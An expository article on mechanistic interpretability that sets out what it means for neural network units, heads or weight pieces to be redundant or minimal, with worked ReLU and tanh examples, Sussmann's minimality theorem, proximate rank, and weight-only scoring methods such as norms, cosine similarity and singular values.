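# Finding redundant parts of a neural network from its weights, and testing claims of minimality

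## What it means for a component to be redundant

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies a trained network's weights, and the values it computes with them, to work out how it produces its outputs. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of a network's parameters take no part in its computation and obscure the structure of those that do. To explain a network without unnecessary parts, a researcher has to find these parameters and leave them out. They are usually called "redundant", but that word covers several claims that need different evidence.

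### Weights, activations and components

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the values it computes on the way from input to output, vary with the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the parameters as the implementation of an algorithm that transforms the activations in a series of steps. A researcher can inspect the weights without running the network, whereas any claim about activations holds only for the inputs the researcher examined.

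The simplest working part is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), where $\text{relu}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Later neurons multiply the result by the unit's outgoing weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read an algorithm for detecting curves from the connections between neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. A test for redundancy should be able to determine whether such weights belong in the explanation.

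Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of neurons, while attention layers consist of heads that move information between positions. A head's query-key matrix determines which positions it reads from, and its output-value matrix determines what it copies from them into the stream. The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one without changing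 the outputs of the others in that layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues use the output-value matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, to illustrate how weights can vary without changing the network's output. Only the product affects the output, so infinitely many pairs of $W_O$ and $W_V$ make the same head, and a single entry of either matrix has no fixed meaning.

A component is any part of a network that one can remove on its own, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a rank-one piece of a weight matrix (one with a single input direction and a single output direction). Whether a part is redundant therefore depends on how one divides the network into components. None of the architectural parts is an obviously natural unit. Sharkey and colleagues point out that neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things; one InceptionV1 neuron that Olah and colleagues describe responds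 to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The choice of unit can also change the result of an experiment. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), explanations built from whole blocks overlapped so heavily that removing one task's parts damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own parts did. Explanations built from single neurons were specific to their task but inconsistent.

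### Ablation, circuits and short explanations

To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output or weights with zero, an average, or a value from another input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used averages to study how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, picks the name that ends a sentence. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant. The researchers instead used averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammatical pattern but erased the information about which name to pick.

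The result was a circuit, a subset of the network's components and their connections that is supposed to carry out a given task. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. They judged it by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and later work has kept these three standards. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the full network, complete if it contains every component the network uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use "faithfulness" in a stricter sense. They split the weights into pieces and require that the pieces add up to the original weights, because two networks with different weights can behave identically.

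Braun and colleagues favor short explanations because a neuron-by-neuron account of a network, though perfectly accurate, is unnecessarily long and does not reveal the underlying mechanisms. They appeal to the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of some data is the shortest one. Smaller circuits are also easier to check exhaustively, since each superfluous connection doubles the number of subsets to test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives the example of a circuit with 13 connections, which has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test every one, whereas a circuit with 400 connections has $2^{400}$.

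### Four claims behind one word

When somebody calls a component redundant, the claim may be any of these:

1. The component is exactly redundant: one can remove it, if need be after adjusting other weights, with no change in output on any possible input.
2. The component is substitutable: it and some other component can do each other's job, so either can go but not both.
3. The component is inactive: its output is at or near zero on the inputs examined, whatever the size of its weights.
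4. The component is unnecessary on one input: removing it leaves the output on that input unchanged, whatever it does elsewhere.

Exact redundancy is the strongest claim and, at least in theory, the rarest. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer for which a smaller network computes the identical function. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce such a network, although training does not draw weights at random. Two weaker standards are more common in practice. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) uses the first, which requires identical outputs only within a bounded domain, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The second is redundancy on a distribution, which requires that removing the component change the output by less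 than a stated tolerance on a stated set of inputs.

Inactivity is easy to observe but hard to guarantee. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) note in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* that certifying that a ReLU neuron never fires requires covering all valid inputs, while one input on which it fires refutes the claim. A neuron that was inactive on a million samples is therefore only a candidate for redundancy, since it might fire on another valid input.

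Substitution can mislead an experimenter who removes one part at a time, because another part may take over the removed part's job. Wang and colleagues found "Backup Name Mover Heads" in GPT-2 small, which start moving the right name to the output when the researchers ablate the heads that normally do so. Similarly, the model still performed well when they knocked out any single MLP layer after the first, but it could not do the task when they knocked out all of those layers. This is consistent with substitution but doesn't prove it, since many small losses could also add up to a failure. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons reproduced a small model's predictions on nearly all of 16 prompts. For some prompts, though, the model kept much of its probability for the right word even after the researchers ablated a circuit that could produce the word by itself, which suggests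 a second pathway.

A head's weight of zero for some token is also weak evidence about whether handling that token matters. Elhage and colleagues observe that the weight may be zero because another head already attends to the token and does the work.

Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in one mechanism, possibly spread over many neurons and layers. Changing that mechanism changes the output on text that requires the fact, but they argue that setting it to zero should have no effect on any other text. A full description of the network must therefore include the mechanism, even though it is unnecessary on almost every input.

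### A network with four units

A network small enough to check by hand can show all four. It takes one number $x$ and computes

$$y = h_1 + h_2 + 5h_3 + 0h_4,$$

$$h_1 = h_2 = \text{relu}(x), \quad h_3 = \text{relu}(x-10), \quad h_4 = \text{relu}(x+1).$$

Suppose that all the available data lie between 0 and 5.

Unit $h_4$ is exactly redundant because its outgoing weight is zero, so its value does not affect the output for any $x$. On the data, its activation ranges from 1 to 6 and is the largest in the network at every point, so somebody who looked only at activations would probably keep it.

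Unit $h_3$ can wrongly appear redundant. It has the largest outgoing weight of the four units, but it outputs zero on all the data because it is active only when $x > 10$. Deleting it changes nothing between 0 and 5, but at $x = 12$ it lowers the network's output from $12 + 12 + 5 \cdot 2 = 34$ to 24. The deletion is safe if inputs above 10 can never occur, because the smaller network then matches the original on every input it will receive. The absence of such inputs from the sample does not show that they can never occur.

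Bushnaq and colleagues discuss the same worry about parameters that look free on the training data. Their partial answer is that many training procedures penalise large weights, and so tend to push parameters that do nothing on the data towards zero. This would tend to shrink the 5 in front of $h_3$, but a given network could still have a weight like this one.

Units $h_1$ and $h_2$ contribute equally to the output $y$ for every input $x$. At $x = 2$ each contributes 2, so $y$ is 4. Deleting $h_1$ reduces $y$ to 2, so by an ablation test $h_1$ is necessary. But doubling the outgoing weight of $h_2$ then restores the original output for every $x$. One of the two units is therefore superfluous in the parameters, although the network as it stands uses both at runtime. These results are compatible because the ablation tests whether this network needs $h_1$ when its other weights are held fixed,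 while the repair shows that the same function can be computed without $h_1$ if those weights can change.

If the output is clipped at 1, so that the network returns $\min(y, 1)$, either twin can substitute for the other on some inputs without any repair. At $x = 2$ the full network returns 1. Removing either $h_1$ or $h_2$ reduces the sum to 2, which is still clipped to 1. Someone who tested each unit separately on this input would find each unnecessary, but deleting both would change the output to 0. The single-unit result also doesn't hold for all inputs. At $x = 0.3$ the full network returns 0.6 and a network with one twin returns 0.3, so both twins are necessary there. The backup heads in GPT-2 small differ from the twins in that they take over only after an ablation, whereas $h_1$ and $h_2$ both contribute from the start.

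### Three things "minimal" can mean

"Minimal" has a similar range of meanings. Network minimality means that no smaller network of the same type computes the same function. The unclipped example is not minimal in this sense, since $2\,\text{relu}(x) + 5\,\text{relu}(x-10)$ needs only two units, and one unit is enough on the data alone.

A circuit is minimal if every component is necessary for the task. If the task is to compute the unclipped output between 0 and 5, the circuit of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is minimal because removing either unit halves the output. A single unit could have produced the same output, so a network that is not minimal can contain a minimal circuit. With the clip, and on inputs from 1 to 5, there are two minimal circuits, $h_1$ alone and $h_2$ alone, and neither is complete.

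Per-input minimality means that as few components as possible reproduce the output on each single input. If the components are units, the unclipped network needs two at $x = 2$ and three at $x = 12$. Braun and colleagues allow a component to span several neurons, so one piece could hold the weights of both twins, and the counts would drop to one and two. (Later methods train a score from 0 to 1, the causal importance, to predict which pieces an input can do without.)

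The smallest circuit that performs a task can differ between networks trained on that task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a binary sequence has so far contained an odd or even number of ones, all of which reached 100% accuracy. In each network, the researchers replaced the activations of every possible set of hidden units with those from a different input, to find the smallest set that carried the answer in more than 90% of cases. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Even within one network, a search may not find a unique circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a search algorithm run on varied inputs returned circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable.

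The table compares how each unit looks from the weights with what it does at runtime, for the unclipped network and data between 0 and 5. None of the four original units both looks necessary from the weights and contributes to the output on this data, but the unit made by merging the twins does both.

| | Used at runtime on the data | Not used at runtime on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Looks removable in the weights | $h_1$ and $h_2$: duplicates, so either can go once the other's outgoing weight doubles | $h_4$: outgoing weight of zero |
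| Does not look removable in the weights | The merged unit $2\,\text{relu}(x)$ that replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $h_3$: outgoing weight of 5, but silent up to $x = 10$ |

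## Finding units that the weights prove removable

For one simple kind of network, the weights alone settle how many units are superfluous. The network has a single hidden layer, and its units apply the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. With one input $x$ and $h$ hidden units it computes

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i),$$

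where $b_i$ is a unit's incoming weight, $c_i$ its bias and $a_i$ its outgoing weight, and $d$ is a bias on the output. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that such a network is minimal exactly when it meets none of four conditions. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists them:

1. Some unit has an outgoing weight of zero.
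2. Some unit has an incoming weight of zero, so its output is constant.
3. Two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias.
4. Two units have opposite incoming weights and opposite biases.

The theorem also holds for several inputs and outputs, with vectors in place of $a_i$ and $b_i$.

### Why no other redundancy is possible

Each condition clearly makes a unit removable. The harder half of the theorem is that a network meeting none of them has no smaller equivalent. This follows if tanh units whose incoming weights or biases still differ after sign flips can never cancel one another.

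One way to show this is to let $x$ be a complex number. We can flip signs so that every $b_i$ is positive. The function tanh is infinite at $i\pi/2$, so the unit $\tanh(bx+c)$ is infinite at $x = (-c + i\pi/2)/b$, which is $\pi/(2b)$ above the real line. The units with the largest $b$ therefore have the lowest such points, and if several units share that $b$, their different biases put the points in different places. Each of these units is infinite at a point where all the others are finite. If some weighted sum of the units, plus a constant, is zero for every real $x$, then it is also zero wherever it is defined in the complex plane, so it cannot become infinite anywhere. The units with the largest $b$ must therefore all have a coefficient of zero. Repeating the argument for each next largest $b$ shows that every coefficient is zero. *Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related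 Functions* (2024) gives results of this type for several activation functions, including tanh, partly by comparing how fast the functions grow.

Suppose a network with $h$ units meets none of the conditions and a second network computes the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so every unit of the first must cancel against a matching unit of the second. The second network therefore has at least $h$ units. If it has exactly $h$ units, it can differ from the first only in the order of its units and in sign flips.

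### From three units to one

The conditions lead directly to a procedure for shrinking a network. Farrugia-Roberts gives a version in three stages:

1. Delete each unit whose incoming weight is zero, and add its constant contribution, $a_i\tanh(c_i)$, to the output bias.
2. Wherever a remaining incoming weight is negative, flip the signs of $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$, which leaves the function unchanged. Then merge all units that have the same incoming weight and bias by adding up their outgoing weights.
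3. Delete every merged unit whose outgoing weight is now zero.

The last stage has to follow the merging because merging can produce new zeros. Two identical units with outgoing weights of 3 and −3 are both active, but their contributions cancel, so they merge into a unit with an outgoing weight of 0. If one finds the duplicates by sorting, the running time grows only as $h \log h$. Farrugia-Roberts calls the number of units left at the end the rank of the parameters, and by Sussmann's theorem no network with fewer units computes the same function.

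As an example, take

$$f(x) = 3\tanh(2x+1) + \tanh(-2x-1) + 2\tanh(0.5) + 0.1.$$

The third unit has an incoming weight of zero and contributes $2\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.924$ on every input, so the first stage deletes it and raises the output bias from 0.1 to 1.024. The second unit is the first with its signs reversed. Flipping it gives $-\tanh(2x+1)$, and merging it with the first leaves an outgoing weight of $3 - 1 = 2$. The result is

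$$f(x) = 2\tanh(2x+1) + 1.024,$$

with the constant rounded to three decimals. Two of the three units were exactly redundant.

As with the twin ReLU units of the earlier example, ablation would not have shown this. Setting the second unit to zero changes the output by 0.76 at $x = 0$, and setting the third to zero lowers it by 0.924 everywhere. (Replacing the third unit with its average would change nothing, since a constant always equals its average.)

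The individual weights of the redundant pair also mean little. Outgoing weights of 3 and 1 give the same function as 10 and 8, or any other two numbers whose difference is 2. Farrugia-Roberts proved in his work on functional equivalence that, because of this freedom, a path of straight segments in weight space connects any two equivalent versions of a compressible network of a given size, and the function stays the same along the whole path. He also showed that seven segments are enough if half the units could compute the same function.

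### Why ReLU networks are harder

Because $\text{relu}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\text{relu}(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. A search for duplicates therefore has to include units whose vectors of incoming weights and bias are positive multiples of each other, which takes only slightly more work than finding exact matches.

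The identity $\text{relu}(z) - \text{relu}(-z) = z$ causes more trouble. Consider

$$g(x) = \text{relu}(2x-1) - \text{relu}(1-2x) + \text{relu}(-2x) + 1.$$

None of the three units is constant or has a zero outgoing weight, and no two are positive multiples of each other, so a search for silent, constant or duplicate units would find nothing to remove. But the first two add up to $2x - 1$, so $g(x) = 2x + \text{relu}(-2x) = \text{relu}(2x)$, and one unit can replace all three. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use the same identity in the other direction, to expand one unit into three.

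Also checking for opposite pairs does not fully solve the problem, because an opposite pair leaves a linear term, and whether the other units can cancel or absorb it depends on all of them together. Ramakrishnan (2026) proved in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* that, with one hidden layer, the identity that produces this term is the only source of equivalent weights beyond reordering, rescaling, and zero, constant or duplicate units. The paper also gives a sufficient condition for a network with one output to have unique weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. Every outgoing weight must be nonzero, and no unit's incoming weights and bias may be a positive or negative multiple of another's. The vectors formed by multiplying each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight must also have no selection that sums to zero, whatever signs they are given. For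 twenty units, this last requirement covers about 3.5 billion signed selections, compared with 190 pairs.

Ramakrishnan's example of a network that fails the last requirement has two inputs and three units:

$$\text{relu}(x_1+x_2-2) + \text{relu}(-x_1-1) + \text{relu}(-x_2-1) - 6.$$

Reversing the signs inside all three units and changing the final constant to −10 gives the same function. Yet no unit is removable, because the function has kinks along three different lines and each unit can produce a kink along only one. If a tanh network's weights are not unique up to reordering and sign flips, some unit is removable, but this inference fails for ReLU. The example also contradicts a lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), because it meets the lemma's conditions but its weights are not unique up to reordering and rescaling.

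### Deeper networks

Much of the theory of deeper ReLU networks concerns whether a network's function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling. If it does, the network is identifiable and cannot contain an exactly redundant unit. Otherwise, one could replace that unit with one that has any incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero, which would change the weights but not the function.

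A ReLU unit switches on along a boundary, where the network's output usually has a kink. The boundaries of first-layer units are flat, while those of later units bend where they cross the boundary of an earlier one. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this geometry to reconstruct a network's weights from its function, although *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) notes that their method has trouble with scale and with complex architectures. Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output and have at least two units each, not counting the output layer. According to Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, they showed that the function determines the weights for an open set of weights, provided these are compared only with other generic weights, which excludes certain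 exceptional cases. Grillo and Montúfar dropped the requirements that layers never get wider and that the other weights be generic, leaving only the minimum width of two.

An open set has positive volume, but it need not include most networks. Grillo and Montúfar also found open sets of deep ReLU networks that are minimal but not identifiable. Their weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function, even though no unit can be removed. Such freedom in the weights therefore doesn't prove that a unit is superfluous.

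Exact redundancy is also more common in deep ReLU networks than in Sussmann's setting. For example, a unit in the second hidden layer always outputs zero if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs come from ReLU units and are never negative. Small changes to its weights don't alter this. If the first layer has two units and all signs are random, the chance that a second-layer unit is redundant in this way is one in eight, and it halves with each additional unit in the first layer.

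Some redundancy involves several layers at once. Zhang and Bölcskei point out that $\text{relu}(1-\text{relu}(1-x))$ equals $\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x-1)$ for every $x$, although the first needs two hidden layers and the second needs one. No operation within a single layer can turn one into the other. Their theorem covers all such cases for inputs between 0 and 1, apart from degenerate networks. They translate each network into a formula in a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1, and show that two networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of that logic turn one formula into the other in finitely many steps. The axioms therefore provide a complete set of rewriting rules, but completeness alone does not provide a fast way to find the smallest equivalent network.

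According to Zhang and Bölcskei, deep tanh networks have no redundancy of this multi-layer kind. An older paper, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993), proves that the output of a deep tanh network on all inputs determines its architecture and weights, apart from technicalities. The theorem assumes that no weight or bias is zero, that no two units in a layer have biases of the same size, and that the ratios of certain weights are not simple fractions. A layer with duplicate units violates the second assumption, so the theorem does not cover some of the networks in which one would look for redundancy.

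Three of Sussmann's conditions remain useful in deeper networks. Farrugia-Roberts observes that silent, constant and duplicate units can arise in any feed-forward layer, whatever its activation function. Finding one proves that a unit can go. Finding none does not prove that the network is minimal. (Transformers add the symmetries of their attention matrices.)

### Networks that nearly meet the conditions

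Trained weights are rarely exactly zero or exactly equal, so a literal application of Sussmann's conditions will usually remove nothing. Farrugia-Roberts therefore asks how close a network is to a compressible one. He defines the proximate rank of a set of weights $w$ as the lowest rank one can reach by changing each weight and bias by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{prank}_\varepsilon(w) = \min\{\text{rank}(u) : \|u - w\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

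His algorithm for estimating it, in tanh networks with one hidden layer, relaxes the three stages of the exact procedure. It first drops units whose incoming weight is within $\varepsilon$ of zero. It then goes through the remaining units in order, adding each to an existing group if its incoming weight and bias are within $\varepsilon$ of those of the group's first member, and otherwise starting a new group with it. Finally, it drops any group of $m$ units whose combined outgoing weight is within $m\varepsilon$ of zero.

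The result is an upper bound on the proximate rank, and it can depend on the order of the units. Suppose three units have incoming weights of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, each with a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the algorithm starts from 2.0, it groups the first two units and leaves the third alone, which gives a bound of 2. If it starts from 2.1, it groups all three and gives a bound of 1, which is the true proximate rank.

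Avoiding such mistakes in every case is hard. Farrugia-Roberts proved that the following problem is NP-complete: given a tanh network with one hidden layer, a radius $\varepsilon$ and a number $r$, decide whether the proximate rank is at most $r$. One can check a proposed "yes" quickly, but no algorithm can answer every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Computing the proximate rank itself is at least as hard, whereas the exact rank takes little more than a sort. (The complexity of finding a minimal circuit is a separate question.)

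The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether $r$ squares of side $2\varepsilon$ can cover a given set of points in the plane. Farrugia-Roberts turns each point into a unit whose incoming weight and bias are the point's coordinates. He shifts the points so that every coordinate is at least $2\varepsilon$ and sets every outgoing weight to $2\varepsilon$, so no permitted change can make a unit silent or constant. Merging is then the only way to reduce the number of units, and a group of units can merge exactly when one square covers all their points. A fast method for computing proximate rank would therefore also solve the covering problem quickly. Networks without biases are no easier in the worst case, because finding groups of outgoing weights that cancel is also hard.

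These are worst-case results about specially constructed weights, and the networks people train may be easy cases. Farrugia-Roberts compares the problem to k-means clustering, which is also hard in theory, although a simple algorithm often does well in practice. He leaves open how often trained networks lie near compressible ones, but cites Casper and colleagues (2021), who found many units with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove or merge them with little loss of performance. That evidence is encouraging, but it concerns the units' outputs and doesn't show that their weights were nearly equal.

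One also has to work out how much a small difference in weights changes the output. Changing $b$ and $c$ by $\varepsilon$ can change $a\tanh(bx+c)$ by as much as $|a|\,\varepsilon\,(|x|+1)$, so the same $\varepsilon$ may be harmless for one unit and serious for another with a large outgoing weight. Conversely, a network whose weights are far from those of any compressible network may still have a good smaller approximation, since quite different weights can produce similar functions, and the smaller network may only need to match the original on certain inputs.

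Proximate rank can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts gives the example of $2\varepsilon\tanh(2\varepsilon x)$ with a second unit whose outgoing weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output. If the second unit's incoming weight is also zero, changing each weight by $\varepsilon$ can turn the pair into $\varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon x) - \varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon x)$, so the proximate rank is 0. If its incoming weight is $5\varepsilon$, changes of that size cannot make the two units match, and the proximate rank is 1.

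### What an exact proof covers

When the exact conditions hold, the conclusion applies to every input, so it requires no data. In the three-unit example, the one-unit replacement is correct at both $x = 0$ and $x = 10^6$.

The proof does not identify the units that a particular computation uses. The first two units of the original network both contribute to its output, as the twin ReLU units do, although one would be enough. A minimal network may also contain units that a particular computation doesn't need. If every input is above 5, the remaining unit in $2\tanh(2x+1) + 1.024$ is so close to its maximum that replacing its term with the constant 2 changes the output by at most about a billionth. The unit is still necessary under Sussmann's theorem, because it matters for inputs near zero.

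## Scoring components from weights alone

Trained transformers rarely meet the exact conditions for redundancy, so researchers score each component by how removable it looks from the weights. These scores need no data and little computing time, but they only identify candidates, and each score misses some kinds of redundancy.

### Norms and cosine similarity

The simplest score is the norm, or length, of a component's weight vector, $\|w\| = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. For a matrix, the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the same formula applied to all its entries. An MLP neuron with activation $a$ adds the vector $a\,w_{\text{out}}$, whose length is $|a|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|$, to the residual stream. A neuron with a very small outgoing norm therefore changes the residual stream little unless its activation is very large. But the norm doesn't measure whether the neuron ever fires, which was the problem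 with unit $h_3$ in the four-unit network, or whether any later layer reads the direction it writes to.

Part of the norm can even be provably irrelevant. In GPT-2, every layer reads the stream through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Anything a neuron adds equally to all coordinates therefore has no effect. If a neuron's outgoing weights are $(5, 5, 5, 6)$, their norm is 10.5, but subtracting their mean of 5.25 leaves a norm of only 0.87. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, subtract this mean before they score any neuron. (Llama models use a variant of normalisation that does not subtract the mean, so there the full vector counts.)

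Cosine similarity compares the directions of two weight vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A value near 1 between the incoming weights of two neurons suggests that one could merge them, but only if the comparison includes the biases. In the four-unit network, $\text{relu}(x)$ and $\text{relu}(x-10)$ have the same incoming weight, so their similarity is 1 without the biases. With the biases appended, the vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -10)$, and the similarity drops to 0.1. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, which do not matter for ReLU because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, lacks this property, so in GPT-2 the lengths must match too.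 Comparing neurons in pairs also misses any redundancy that involves three or more of them, such as the three ReLU units that collapsed into one.

### Singular values and effective rank

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Piece $i$ measures how much of the input lies along the unit vector $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs it along the unit vector $u_i$. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. Dropping the pieces with the smallest singular values gives the closest matrix of the resulting rank in Frobenius norm, so these pieces seem like good candidates for removal.

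The effective rank estimates how many pieces matter. A common definition divides each singular value by the sum of all the singular values to get fractions $p_i$, then computes $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 9 and 1 give about 1.4.

Both scores measure how much the matrix would change, which can be quite different from how much its output would change. Dropping piece $i$ changes the output by $\sigma_i\,|v_i \cdot x|$. Suppose the singular values are 10 and 0.1, and a typical input has size 1 along $v_1$ and 1,000 along $v_2$. The piece with the large singular value then contributes 10, and the other contributes 100. (Scores that also use activations can correct for this.)

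The individual singular components of a weight matrix are not always well defined. If two singular values are equal, rotating their vectors together gives an equally valid decomposition. Lieberum (2022), in *formalizing composition*, therefore requires a measure of how two matrices interact to give the same result for every valid decomposition. If the values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the vectors by a large angle.

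### Different weights for the same head

Scoring either factor of $W_{OV}$ alone can mislead, because only the product affects the head's output. Consider a head with one internal dimension in a model whose stream has two:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $W_V$ by 10 and $W_O$ by 1/10 leaves $W_{OV}$, and therefore what the head does, unchanged. But the norm of $W_V$ rises from 2.24 to 22.4 and the norm of $W_O$ falls from 3.16 to 0.32, so this rescaling could move the head to the bottom of a ranking by the norm of $W_O$. The norm of $W_{OV}$ is 7.07 in both cases.

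When a head has several internal dimensions, replacing $W_V$ with $AW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O A^{-1}$ leaves its output unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$. A score should therefore use the product $W_O W_V$, or another property that $A$ doesn't change, such as the set of directions the head can write to.

Similarly, replacing $W_Q$ by $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(A^\top)^{-1}W_K$, for any invertible matrix $A$, does not change the head's attention scores. The score for a pair of stream vectors $x$ and $y$ is $(W_Q x)^\top (W_K y)$, which depends only on $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and the replacement leaves this product unchanged.

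Rotary position encoding, which most recent language models use, restricts this freedom. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the attention score depends on the distance between the tokens. For one pair with query $(q_1, q_2)$ and key $(k_1, k_2)$, multiplying $q_1$ by 10 and dividing $k_1$ by 10 preserves the dot product $q_1k_1 + q_2k_2$. But at a distance where the encoding rotates the key by 90 degrees relative to the query, the dot product is $-q_1k_2 + q_2k_1$, and the same change makes it $-10q_1k_2 + q_2k_1/10$. If every pair rotates at its own speed, the only changes that preserve the score at every distance are rotating a pair's query and key by the same angle, and multiplying the whole query pair by a number while dividing the whole key pair by it. Because of the rotation, $W_{QK}$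 describes the head only at distance zero in these models.

### Random matrices as a baseline

We also need to know what score to expect by chance. Suppose we fill a 2 × 2 matrix with 1s and −1s by tossing a coin for each entry. Half the time the rows are parallel, and the singular values are 2 and 0. Otherwise both singular values are $\sqrt{2}$. A singular value of zero in such a matrix is therefore not evidence of learning.

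For large matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the expected spread. If an $m \times n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, almost all its singular values lie between

$$s\sqrt{n}\left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad s\sqrt{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\right).$$

The MLP matrices in GPT-2 small connect 768 stream dimensions to 3,072 neurons. A random matrix of this shape with $s = 0.02$ has singular values from about 0.55 to 1.66. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, so the matrix can have a tail of tiny singular values before any training.

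Cosine similarities also need a baseline. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, but a layer of 3,072 neurons has 4.7 million pairs, and the most similar pair would reach almost 0.2 by chance.

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* compares GPT-2's query-key matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a single random matrix. Each $W_{QK}$ is a product of two matrices and has rank at most 64, so at least 704 of its 768 singular values are zero by design. A closer baseline would multiply two random matrices with the shapes of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, use diagnostics based on the law to follow query-key matrices through pretraining. They compare ordinary attention with two versions of multi-head latent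 attention, which compresses the keys and values to save memory.

An exploratory proposal from 2026 sorts heads by the shape of their query-key spectrum. The method squares each head's singular values, divides them by their average, and groups heads with similar histograms into six clusters. If one head proved unimportant for a task, a researcher could then give the rest of its cluster a lower priority. The average spectrum of each cluster came close to a gamma distribution in models from the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families. But all these models use rotary encoding, so the spectra describe their heads only at distance zero. The number of clusters was also chosen for visual clarity, and the proposal leaves open whether heads in one cluster do similar jobs, so cluster membership is not yet a reason to remove a head.

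In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found that a matrix in a small image classifier can be necessary even if it still looks random after training. They trained one network normally and another in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. The normal network reached 53% accuracy and the lazy one 44%. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values from three layers had a negligible effect on the normal network's accuracy but significantly reduced the lazy network's.

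In a second test, they froze the first two layers of a network at their random starting values and trained the rest, reaching 46% accuracy. They then removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers. Accuracy fell to chance, while a fully trained network stayed at 50% after the same treatment. The trained layers apparently depended on details of the random ones.

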